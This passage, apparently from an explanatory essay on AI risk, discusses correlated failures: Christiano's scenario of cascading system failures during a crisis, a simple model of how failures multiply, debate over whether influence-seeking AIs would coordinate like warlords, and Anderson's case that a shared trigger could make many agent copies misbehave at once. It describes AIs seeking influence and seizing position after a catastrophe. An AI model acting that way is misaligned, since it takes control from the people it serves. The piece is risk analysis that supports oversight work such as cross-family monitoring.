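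In Christiano's scenario, society would come to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. He expects the catastrophe to start during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. A few systems would fail because the crisis put them in conditions unlike their training. Their failures would worsen the crisis and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions. AIs that wanted influence would no longer have a reason to behave well, because they could gain more by securing their position in the aftermath.

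A simple model shows how a crisis could make failures spread much further. Suppose each failed system causes *r* others to fail on average. If *r* is below 1, one failure leads to a total of 1/(1 − *r*) failures, counting the original, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, nothing in the model limits the chain, and it can spread through most of the economy. A crisis could raise *r* by leaving every system with less to spare, and similarity could raise it further because whatever breaks one system is likely to break its copies.

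The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the AIs with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other to prevent one. He pointed out that world leaders could all launch coups at the same time but are unlikely to. Dai replied that many military commanders became warlords in early twentieth-century China without strong agreement among themselves. He thought today's leaders hold back because they would gain little from a coup. AIs might see more to gain, especially if they expected people to take back control later.

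Ngo thought that enough AIs would struggle to act together if each was about as powerful as a company, but could do so fairly easily if each was as powerful as a country. A year later, he lowered his confidence in the whole scenario because it was too vague. It doesn't specify what the failing systems do, or whether they would need to control armies or power grids before people could no longer recover. This gap is serious because societies have recovered from many chains of failures, including large blackouts and bank runs. Christiano answers that this time, powerful AIs that people couldn't remove would still be there afterwards. The risk of a permanent catastrophe, unlike that of a very expensive accident, therefore depends on AIs seeking influence.

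### Misconduct without a lasting plan

AIs could turn on people together without having a long-term goal. Anderson argued in August 2026 that an agent might behave well in almost every situation and badly in one, and that other copies in that situation would probably behave badly too. He says many agents could end up in such a situation if bad ideas spread from agent to agent, or if they encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a popular website or the codebase where an AI company's agents all work.

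His main example of agents influencing each other is the OpenAI incident described earlier, although he notes that those agents may already have been misbehaving. Vaid's experiments, in which rule-breaking spread through networks of coding agents, also suggest that agents can influence each other.

A thousand agents that read the same file could all misbehave within the same minute, even if none of them pursues hidden goals consistently enough to carry out a long plan. Developers may cite that lack of consistency in current models as evidence of safety, but it may offer no protection against this kind of simultaneous failure. Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, preferably from a different family, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both.

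He considers such failures less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy, whose members could plan and hide. He cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others, which found that the spread of misconduct between agents was easy to limit for now. But he suspects that the ideas that would spread most readily among real agents may be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### How speed changes the danger

Rapid growth is a series of shocks. It changes which agents are present and what they can do, sometimes shifting power suddenly, and leaves less time to recover before the next change. It also discourages gradual upgrades. Suppose a company tries each new model on 5% of its agents for a month before upgrading the rest. If AI ability doubles every three months, the other agents fall behind by a factor of about 1.3 during the trial. If it doubles every week, they fall behind by a factor of about 20,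 so a company worried about its rivals will be tempted to skip the trial. The new model's faults would then affect every agent at the same time.

Forgiveness also becomes riskier during a fast takeoff. An agent can safely overlook a defection that loses it 3 points, but not one that might let its partner overpower it permanently. Agents would therefore have more reason to treat an accident as an attack.

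A shock could nevertheless disrupt less if takeoff were very fast. Christiano expects AI to be less widely used if progress is fast enough, because it would become very powerful before people had built much of the economy around it. He thinks the same basic problem would then arise inside a single AI laboratory. People elsewhere would still know how to run their power stations and hospitals without AI, but this would help little against an AI that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

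A slow takeoff would give people time to learn which failures spread, but they could also come to depend more on AI as the staff who knew how to work without it retired. Christiano thought that reducing this dependence could be very expensive.

A slow takeoff might allow more companies to develop competitive models, but it wouldn't guarantee variety. If one model is slightly better or cheaper than the rest, each company has a reason to choose it, even if the whole economy would be safer with several. A hospital might pay for a backup system from a second supplier to protect its own patients, but it has much less reason to avoid a model just because thousands of other organisations use it. Regulators could require essential services to keep backups that run on unrelated models, or that people can operate by hand. A slow takeoff would give regulators time to do this before the services became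 too dependent on AI to switch.
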